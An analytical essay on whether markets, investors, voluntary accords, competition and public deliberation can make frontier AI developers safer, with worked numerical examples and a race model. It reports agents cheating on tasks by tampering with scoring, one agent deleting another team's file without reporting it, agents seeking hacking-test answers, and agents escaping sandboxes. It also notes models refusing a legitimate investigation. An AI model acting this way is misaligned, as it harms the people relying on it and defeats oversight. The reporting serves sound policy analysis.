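Under California's SB 813, a developer can ignore a bad audit and release its model anyway. The audit then matters only if customers leave, investors sell their shares or a court later hears about it. Supporters of market pressure hope that fear of losing business will make developers careful without anyone ordering them to be.

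For that to happen, customers must know which models are less safe, care about the difference and be able to switch. Suppose 40% of a developer's customers know that a rival's models are safer, a quarter of those care enough to leave, and half of those can switch without much trouble. The developer loses

0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5%

of its customers. These numbers are invented, but they show why a weakness at one step is so damaging. If only 4% of customers knew, the loss would fall to 0.5%, however much those customers cared.

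Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe four ways markets can govern AI: insurance, auditing, procurement (the terms on which organisations buy things) and due diligence (the checks investors make before investing). They want AI companies to disclose risks in a standard form, because buyers and investors know much less about a model than its developer does. They don't claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

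### What buyers can find out

Buyers got better information in December 2026, when the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs 20 models through 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

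OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A customer choosing an agent to work unsupervised would want to know about this difference. But the score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would also get 0.8%. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would see much more cheating than the score suggests.

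The other well-known rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades companies. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, including their testing, safety plans, whistleblower protections and record of harm. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. No company did better than a C+. The table compares some of the grades with the cheating rates, two of which come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

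| Developer | Company grade, July 2026 | Cheating rates of its models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same safety grade, yet Google's worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as OpenAI's best. Google's models also differ so much from one another that a buyer can learn little about any of them from the company's grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

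Neither rating would have given much warning of the summer's break-ins. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and its July edition ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. The cheating test might have detected the tendency to cheat, since OpenAI's agents were apparently looking for the answers to a hacking evaluation, but Gray Swan hadn't published it yet. The test also covers released models, while much of the danger comes from models that only the developer can use.

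Much of the remaining evidence comes from the developers. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and InternetUA notes that most public safety data comes from developers' own tests. Government testers also publish some results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in test records and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

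### Do customers want safer models, and do they leave?

Customers care about some risks to themselves. Tomei and colleagues report that uncertainty about AI risk has kept many large companies from adopting it, and that some AI providers have promised to cover customers' legal losses without limit to keep selling. In 2023, Microsoft made a narrower promise to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over what its AI assistants produced. This promise removed a reason not to buy, but it moved the risk to Microsoft without necessarily reducing it.

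Customers sometimes prefer the worse model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot. People who got flattering answers became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that follows its customers' ratings would therefore make the chatbot more flattering. OpenAI faced similar pressure from customers in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattery. So many users complained that OpenAI brought it back for paying users within days.

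Business customers can also find safeguards inconvenient. Hugging Face, for example, turned to a Chinese model because of refusals. It had a good reason to want fewer refusals, but a developer loses the sale whether or not the customer's reason is good.

At least one boycott has had a measurable effect. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, and OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon. Many angry users deleted ChatGPT. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the app rose by 295% from one day to the next, while Anthropic's Claude climbed to the top of Apple's American app chart. Consumers can therefore switch quickly when a dispute is in the news and a rival app is free to download. The boycott is weaker evidence that customers make developers safer, since these users were objecting to military use,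 and a one-day jump in uninstalls doesn't measure how many people stayed away.

Businesses are slower to switch AI vendors. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in 2025. In the previous year, 11% had changed vendors and 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. Those who switched mostly wanted better performance. A company that has built a model into its software has to rewrite instructions and repeat its tests before it can use another, so it may not switch because of a moderately worse safety score.

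### What investors notice

An investor can press a developer harder than a single customer can, especially when the developer needs billions of dollars for data centres. Tomei and colleagues describe the investor's calculation with a standard formula:

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ.

E is the expected profit, σ is the standard deviation of profit (how widely it could vary), and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a careful developer offers an expected profit of $90 million with a standard deviation of $20 million, and a hasty one offers $100 million with a standard deviation of $60 million.

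| Investor's λ | Careful developer | Hasty developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 − 10 = $80 million | 100 − 30 = $70 million |
| 0.1 | 90 − 2 = $88 million | 100 − 6 = $94 million |

Whether an investor backs a careful developer or a hasty one depends on how cautious the investor is. Tomei and colleagues think investors become less cautious during periods of AI hype, which is when developers raise the most money. They add that poor information can make some investors too timid and others too bold.

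The formula also includes only the investor's own money. Harm to strangers affects it when someone makes the company pay, and Tomei and colleagues' best example fits this pattern. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP's market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%, and the company eventually paid about $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements. Shareholders had good reason to demand safer drilling, but much of that reason came from courts and governments, and the same spill would have cost shareholders less under weaker laws.

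Tomei and colleagues credit investors with pushing BP towards renewable energy, on which they say it was spending $5 billion a year. But an activist investor bought a stake in BP, and a month after the paper appeared, the company cut its planned low-carbon spending by more than that amount and put more money into oil and gas. Shareholders can push a company to be more careful, but they can also make it reverse course when caution looks unprofitable.

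Investors have punished AI companies for mistakes, though not mainly for dangerous ones. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement for Google's chatbot contained a factual error. Investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, so the loss gave its managers as much reason to move faster as to be more accurate. It is harder to tell from share prices how investors reacted to the 2026 break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that summer, and for a company the size of Meta, the effect of one security incident is hard to separate from everything else that moves the price.

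A share sale forces a company to be more candid, because investors can sue if a prospectus hides a serious risk. In the warning about its insurance, Anthropic tells investors that they could bear losses from a catastrophe, but it gives no probability or amount, so they can't put the risk into a formula or compare Anthropic with a rival. Tomei and colleagues' standard disclosures are meant to fix this, and they note that investors managing $59 trillion have endorsed a set of United Nations principles on responsible investment. But signing is easy, and Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* that American signatories' holdings scored no better on environmental and social measures than other investors' holdings.

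### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and xAI's founder Elon Musk signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of its four parts:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into systems.
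- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the fixes happen.

The accord's structure resembles the way banks manage risk, and it covers training, which many product rules don't. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

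A company that breaks the accord faces no automatic penalty. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding". He expected market pressure to make companies comply, telling reporters, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also predicted that the companies would police each other. But the auditor reports to the company's board, so customers and rivals learn of a failure only if the company publishes it, someone leaks it or there is an accident.

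Existing law could still give the promise some force. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice. An accident victim could cite the accord as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable care. If a large developer copies the four parts into its published safety framework, California can enforce them under SB 53. The government can also pressure a company informally, as it did in June. Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Clayton's task force set a 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors, which suggests that some companies hadn't hired them two months after the signing.

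Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised them before, which makes the accord's own effect hard to measure. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Sam Altman said the company wanted to make "very confident safety cases" so that people would be less anxious. OpenAI could equally have been responding to public opinion, to the lawsuits and investigations it was facing, or to its test results.

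### How well companies kept earlier promises

The accord followed eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, including on outside testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

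Those zeros may be too harsh, because the researchers could credit only what was public, and a company that guards its parameters well might say little about how it does so. But customers also see only what is public, and nobody can reward a company for keeping a promise in secret.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that AI companies were doing less on safety than they had publicly promised (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). By July 2026, it had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement for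 it. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone can compare the old and new wording of the companies' published frameworks.

A company has a reasonable excuse for such a change, because if it pauses alone, a less careful rival may take its customers and develop the dangerous capability anyway. That excuse is strongest for the promises that would cost the most to keep. Companies tend to keep publishing documents and running bug bounties because these cost little.

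Other industries have also had trouble with voluntary promises. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, the American chemical industry set up Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. They suggested that, without penalties, the programme attracted companies that wanted a good reputation more than they wanted to improve. The nuclear industry's inspection institute did better, but it had the backing of a licensing agency.

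### Who pays for harm to strangers?

Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay for the safety of people it will never meet. Suppose a business can choose between two AI agents. One cheats in 1% of tasks, while the other cheats in 5% but costs $1 less per task. Each time an agent cheats, the business loses $20 and strangers lose $30.

| | Extra cost of the cheaper agent, per task |
|---|---|
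| To the business | 4% × $20 = $0.80 |
| To strangers | 4% × $30 = $1.20 |
| Total | $2.00 |

The business buys the agent that cheats more because it saves $1 and loses only 80 cents, although the extra harm totals $2. Better ratings wouldn't change that choice, because the business has judged its own interests correctly. It would choose differently if the law made it or the developer pay for the $1.20 of harm that falls on others.

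Shoppers will sometimes pay more to benefit strangers. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) tested this in an American grocery chain. Sales of two popular coffees were almost 10% higher with a Fair Trade label than with a label that made no such promise. But when the researchers raised the price of the cheaper coffee by 9%, its sales fell by 30%. Some customers might also pay a little more for an AI model with a trusted safety label, but a few per cent on the price would fall far short of the expected cost of a catastrophe.

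Governments are the best customers to address this problem, because they are supposed to care about everyone in the country. A government can refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts outside tests, reports incidents quickly and contains its own experiments. The last condition would cover internal deployment, which ordinary customers never see. Tomei and colleagues point to the American military, whose $916 billion annual budget lets it impose detailed security requirements on its suppliers. These requirements have three levels of strictness, and compliance is checked. Walmart and Apple similarly set labour and environmental terms for their suppliers.

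The videoconferencing company Zoom faced this kind of pressure in 2020. New York City's schools stopped using it in April after strangers broke into online classes, and allowed it again in May after the company tightened its security. Tomei and colleagues cite Zoom's decision to hire outside security firms as a success for auditing. All the conditions for market pressure were present, since a large customer had left, the product's faults were widely reported, and free alternatives were available. Federal regulators were also investigating Zoom, which settled with them that November.

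But large buyers don't always ask for more safety. The Pentagon demanded fewer limits on Anthropic's model, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the company gave up the contract over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In July 2025 Trump had ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", which concern a model's opinions more than the risk of accidents. A public buyer's terms depend on who is in office and, unlike a statute, can change without a vote in Congress.

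Strict contract terms also cost money to meet, and Tomei and colleagues accept that such terms can keep smaller suppliers out. A government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests itself. It has much less influence over a developer that doesn't need its business, and almost none over one that gives its model away, because people who download the parameters for free have no contract to cancel.

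## Does competition keep AI under control or weaken safety?

A developer that gives its model away escapes pressure from customers, but it puts pressure on every rival that charges for one. Supporters of open-weight models value that effect because they want many developers, so that no single company or government controls the strongest AI. Others fear that competing developers may skip safety work to get ahead of their rivals.

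### The case for many developers

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai to teach people to build AI, answered the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model against misuse, just as nobody can guarantee a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on a guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The developer's staff keep the full model, which they can study, retrain and use to build a better one.

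If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, Howard expects everyone who wants money or power to seek full access to it. Some would steal the parameters or bribe an employee. Others would train their own model, which he thought cost about $100 million in 2023. The rich and the unscrupulous would end up with the strongest AI, and everyone else would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. He says licensing would make this worse by keeping new competitors out.

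Howard thinks the restrictions are unnecessary if AI progress stalls and create a dangerous imbalance of power if it continues. But between these cases are models that let a small group do great damage without letting their owner dominate society. Mythos, with its hacking skill, is arguably one of them. Howard answers that most people would use AI to create and protect. That helps when defenders can pool their work, as they do with software flaws, but less when a single attacker can do great damage.

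Competition could limit a developer's power in several ways:

- People can turn to a rival model when one refuses a lawful task, slants its answers or goes offline. Hugging Face did this in July, when American models refused to help investigate the break-in.
- Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, whom Howard quotes, argued that this makes security flaws easier to find and fix.
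- Defenders can build free tools on models that they can run and alter themselves.
- A customer who can leave has bargaining power even if it stays. Karthik Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, calls this a "credible right to exit" and thinks it restrains prices. He wrote for the AI insurer Armilla.
- Antitrust enforcement can stop a dominant company from blocking competitors. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search barred it from exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app.

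Several of these depend on the rivals being different. If five developers train on similar data and copy one another's techniques, a customer who switches may find the same flaw in the new model. Open-weight models can worsen this problem, since thousands of companies may build on the same one.

In June 2026 Howard aimed a new proposal at companies that say they want AI to improve itself more slowly. The developer with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. According to Howard, whose thread Willison quoted on his blog, the frontier then stops advancing "by definition". That doesn't follow. A developer in second place could use the leader's model to overtake it, after which the old leader could do the same. The rule would narrow the gap between companies, which is what Howard wants, but it might not slow anyone down. (He doesn't favour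 a slowdown himself.)

### Defensive technology and resilience

Spreading AI widely is safer if the rest of society becomes harder to attack. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this idea central to his philosophy in *d/acc* (2025). He wants to speed up technology in general but favour the kinds that help people defend themselves, such as secure software, air filters that remove viruses, and faster vaccines. He also wants these defences decentralised, so that nobody has to trust one authority for protection. Even so, he proposed that governments be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if milder measures failed.

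Investors have taken some interest in defensive technology. The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for it, according to 80,000 Hours. But markets tend to underfund defences that everyone shares. Suppose 100,000 organisations use the same free software, and repairing a flaw in it would cost $500,000 and save each of them $20. The repair would save $2 million in total, but no single user would pay for it.

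Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor reached a similar policy from a different view of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they made resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, their main approach to catastrophic risk. They also argued that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things worse. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they said they should have made clear that resilience also matters for more diffuse harms.

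They updated the argument in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Controls on nuclear weapons partly work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match a frontier model within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary access to closed ones, and then perhaps research. If these restrictions failed, a society that had relied on them and neglected its other defences would be badly exposed.

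Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is software that searches automatically for security flaws. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would put the barriers at later steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

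Restricting a model and strengthening defences can also work together. If open-weight models reach a dangerous capability L months after closed ones, and defenders need T months to prepare, the public is exposed for

T − L months, or not at all if T is smaller than L.

With a lag of six months, a bank that can repair its systems in four months is safe, while a hospital that needs 24 months is exposed for 18. Restrictions increase the lag (L), and investment in defence reduces the repair time (T). Kapoor and Narayanan count voluntary testing before release among the milder measures. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but worry that governments will stop there. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that in 2026 Washington and the industry poured resources into restricting access to Mythos while underfunding long-term defences.

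Hugging Face's experience modestly supports the case for resilience, since the company detected and stopped OpenAI's agents with its own defences. But Hugging Face is a technology company with skilled staff. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies have much weaker defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that helping them takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at.

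### Why two careful labs might both hurry

Competition could also weaken safety, even if no lab means harm. Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100. If both take care or both hurry, each expects 50. If only one hurries, it expects 80 and its rival expects 20. Hurrying costs the lab 10 in expected accidents and costs the public 30. The table shows one lab's expected result.

| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
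|---|---|---|
| Lab takes care | 50 | 20 |
| Lab hurries | 80 − 10 = 70 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Lab hurries and also pays the public's 30 | 40 | 10 |

Each lab gains 20 by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore hurry and get 40 each, although they would each get 50 if both took care. The public loses 60. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a lab has to pay for the 30 in harm that hurrying does to the public. Taking care then earns it 10 more than hurrying, whether its rival is careful (50 rather than 40) or hasty (20 rather than 10). But the charge has to exceed 20 to make taking care more profitable. If lost evidence, settlements or bankruptcy meant that a lab paid for only half the harm, it would still gain 5 by hurrying.

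A good reputation could do the same job if it were worth more than 20. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says this has been Anthropic's strategy since he helped found the company. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that although a leading company has more influence over the others, being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

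### What more teams and more information do to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

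A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth e, but only if the AI works, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is a slightly greater risk of disaster in the 1 in n cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. The team stops cutting corners when the two are equal, which happens at

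s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams or more enmity reduce safety. A larger μ raises it, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains little. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
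|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team can see how far behind the second team is, and it can be careful without being overtaken only if that gap is large. The average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so when μ = 2, going from two teams to five cuts it from 0.67 to 0.33.

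Neither pattern always holds. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability but 42% when both teams' capabilities are public. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. With enmity of 0.5, μ of 6 and private information, going from two teams to five lowers it from about 2% to 0.5%, because a team in that situation takes risks only if it knows it is weak, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

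The result about information complicates the case for policies based on disclosure. A developer that learns from public rankings that its rival is two weeks behind might become less careful. But the model concerns information about capability, not precautions. Labs that can check one another's safety work can agree to do more of it, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach.

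The model describes a single race in which the first finisher takes everything. Chatbots haven't worked like that so far, since several companies sell them at once. The model fits better if the first company whose AI can build its own successor would leave everyone else behind. It also covers only accidents. Howard fears a single developer with no rivals, but in the model that developer would look perfectly safe, because it would have no reason to skip precautions.

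### How far behind are open-weight models, and who has the market?

Howard wrote in July 2023 that the best open-weight models were about as good as cheaper commercial ones but worse than GPT-4. The gap then narrowed. Stanford's AI Index found that the top closed model's lead over the top open one fell from 8% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put open models' average lag at about three months. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in 2026 that the lag was "at most a few months".

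These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Developers may be using stronger ones internally, so the gap in actual power is probably wider. A lag of a few months can also matter a great deal when progress is fast. The non-profit evaluator METR found that the length of software task an AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can manage tasks only about a third as long as the leader's. That is a real disadvantage for anyone relying on open models to keep a powerful company in check. The lag is also little comfort to people worried about misuse, because today's dangerous capabilities will be free to download within a year.

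Having many models available doesn't mean that customers spread themselves among them. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 estimate of how much businesses used each company's models, Anthropic had 32%, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. American antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the results, and they call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The top three alone came to

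32² + 25² + 20² = 2,049.

Open-weight models had a 13% share, down from 19% six months earlier. But OpenAI had led with 50% at the end of 2023, and rivals had since overtaken it even though the market was concentrated.

The companies also depend on one another. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, although Google sells a competing model. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that judging AI products one by one misses such dependencies, and asks whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) calls for a public alternative because frontier research now costs more than any single university can afford. His research commons would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale computing and access to the best models.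 This would widen access, but it could also add another team to the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

### Release dates under pressure

Competition has changed when companies release models. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open-weight model, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the new competitor "invigorating" and said his company would "pull up some releases". That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models for dangers, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The same month, it revised its safety framework to let it relax some requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

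This is better evidence that testing is hurried than that the hurry does harm, since faster testing can be just as good, and nobody outside the company can easily tell whether it is. There is also evidence that companies sometimes slow down. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a sandbox. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training as well. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Competition evidently leaves companies some room to be careful, though these pauses came after a summer of break-ins and lawsuits, which had made hurrying riskier.

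Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international system able to slow AI development. Experts told Fortune that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed checks that their rivals had slowed down too, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground.

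### May competitors agree to slow down?

In the example with two labs, an agreement to take care would make each lab 10 better off and save the public 60. If hurrying instead meant cutting prices, and benefited the public by 30 rather than harming it by 30, the labs would still do better by agreeing not to hurry, but their agreement would be an ordinary cartel. Antitrust law normally assumes that the public gains when companies compete.

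On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the first part of his essay, in which he called for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) says the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

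The plaintiffs object to an alleged private agreement to slow development, not to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for rules or an exemption, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They trace the agreement to a July statement by senior employees of several labs about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Proving that there was an agreement will be hard. Four executives endorsing an idea in public is not obviously a deal, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege more than similar behaviour by competitors. The plaintiffs, who are subscribers, would also have to show that they lost something.

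A more definite plan would be at greater legal risk. Nicholas Felstead explained why in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), published before the suit. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the competitors' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and an agreement to pause developing and releasing models looks like one.

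Felstead applied this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also what an antitrust plaintiff needs to prove an agreement. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, the antitrust risk is low, but labs may rarely pause. If the labs sign a formal agreement, a court might condemn it outright. Each lab could instead contract separately with the same auditor, which is easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one lab's failed test would still hold back another's product.

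Safety may not be a legal defense for companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous structures. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a carefully monitored AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal officials decide.

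Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin its safety work. The two positions are compatible if they concern different conduct. Labs can probably exchange methods for containing agents with little legal risk, but agreeing on when to stop training is much riskier. A broad waiver could protect companies that wanted to delay expensive products or keep out a rival. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI labs and has suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue new guidance on cooperation between competitors. By June the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into the subject.

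In the White House accord, the companies promised to meet regularly on safety standards, which let the government watch some of this cooperation. But a president's approval doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that informal encouragement from officials didn't protect oil companies that had fixed prices.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold, since companies that stop because the law requires it aren't conspiring. Amodei's November essay outlines legislation that goes partly in this direction, including a speed limit to keep AI from taking over the whole job of building its successors and some way of pacing development at the frontier. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first.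 Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. An American statute wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so Amodei also wants the US government to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

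## What can public deliberation decide about AI?

A legal speed limit on AI development, like the one Amodei outlined in November, would require someone to decide how fast is too fast. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

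That figure is hard to turn into a policy. One person may have been thinking about jobs and another about losing control of machines, and the figure doesn't show how much either would slow AI down or what they would give up to do so. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls provide "only broad indicators" of how people would judge particular proposals. Public deliberation involves far fewer people than polling but requires much more of them.

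### From 7,000 letters to 40 people

A citizens' assembly starts with a lottery. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that the Swiss university centre held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 (about 2.5% of everyone contacted) were willing and able to attend for four days, and the organisers drew 40 participants from them.

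| | 734 respondents | 177 volunteers | 40 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a 10-point scale) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents, so the organisers adjusted each person's chance in the draw to make the group more like the population. The adjustment corrects only for the traits they chose to balance. If people who give up two weekends are more worried about AI than other people, that bias can remain after the draw.

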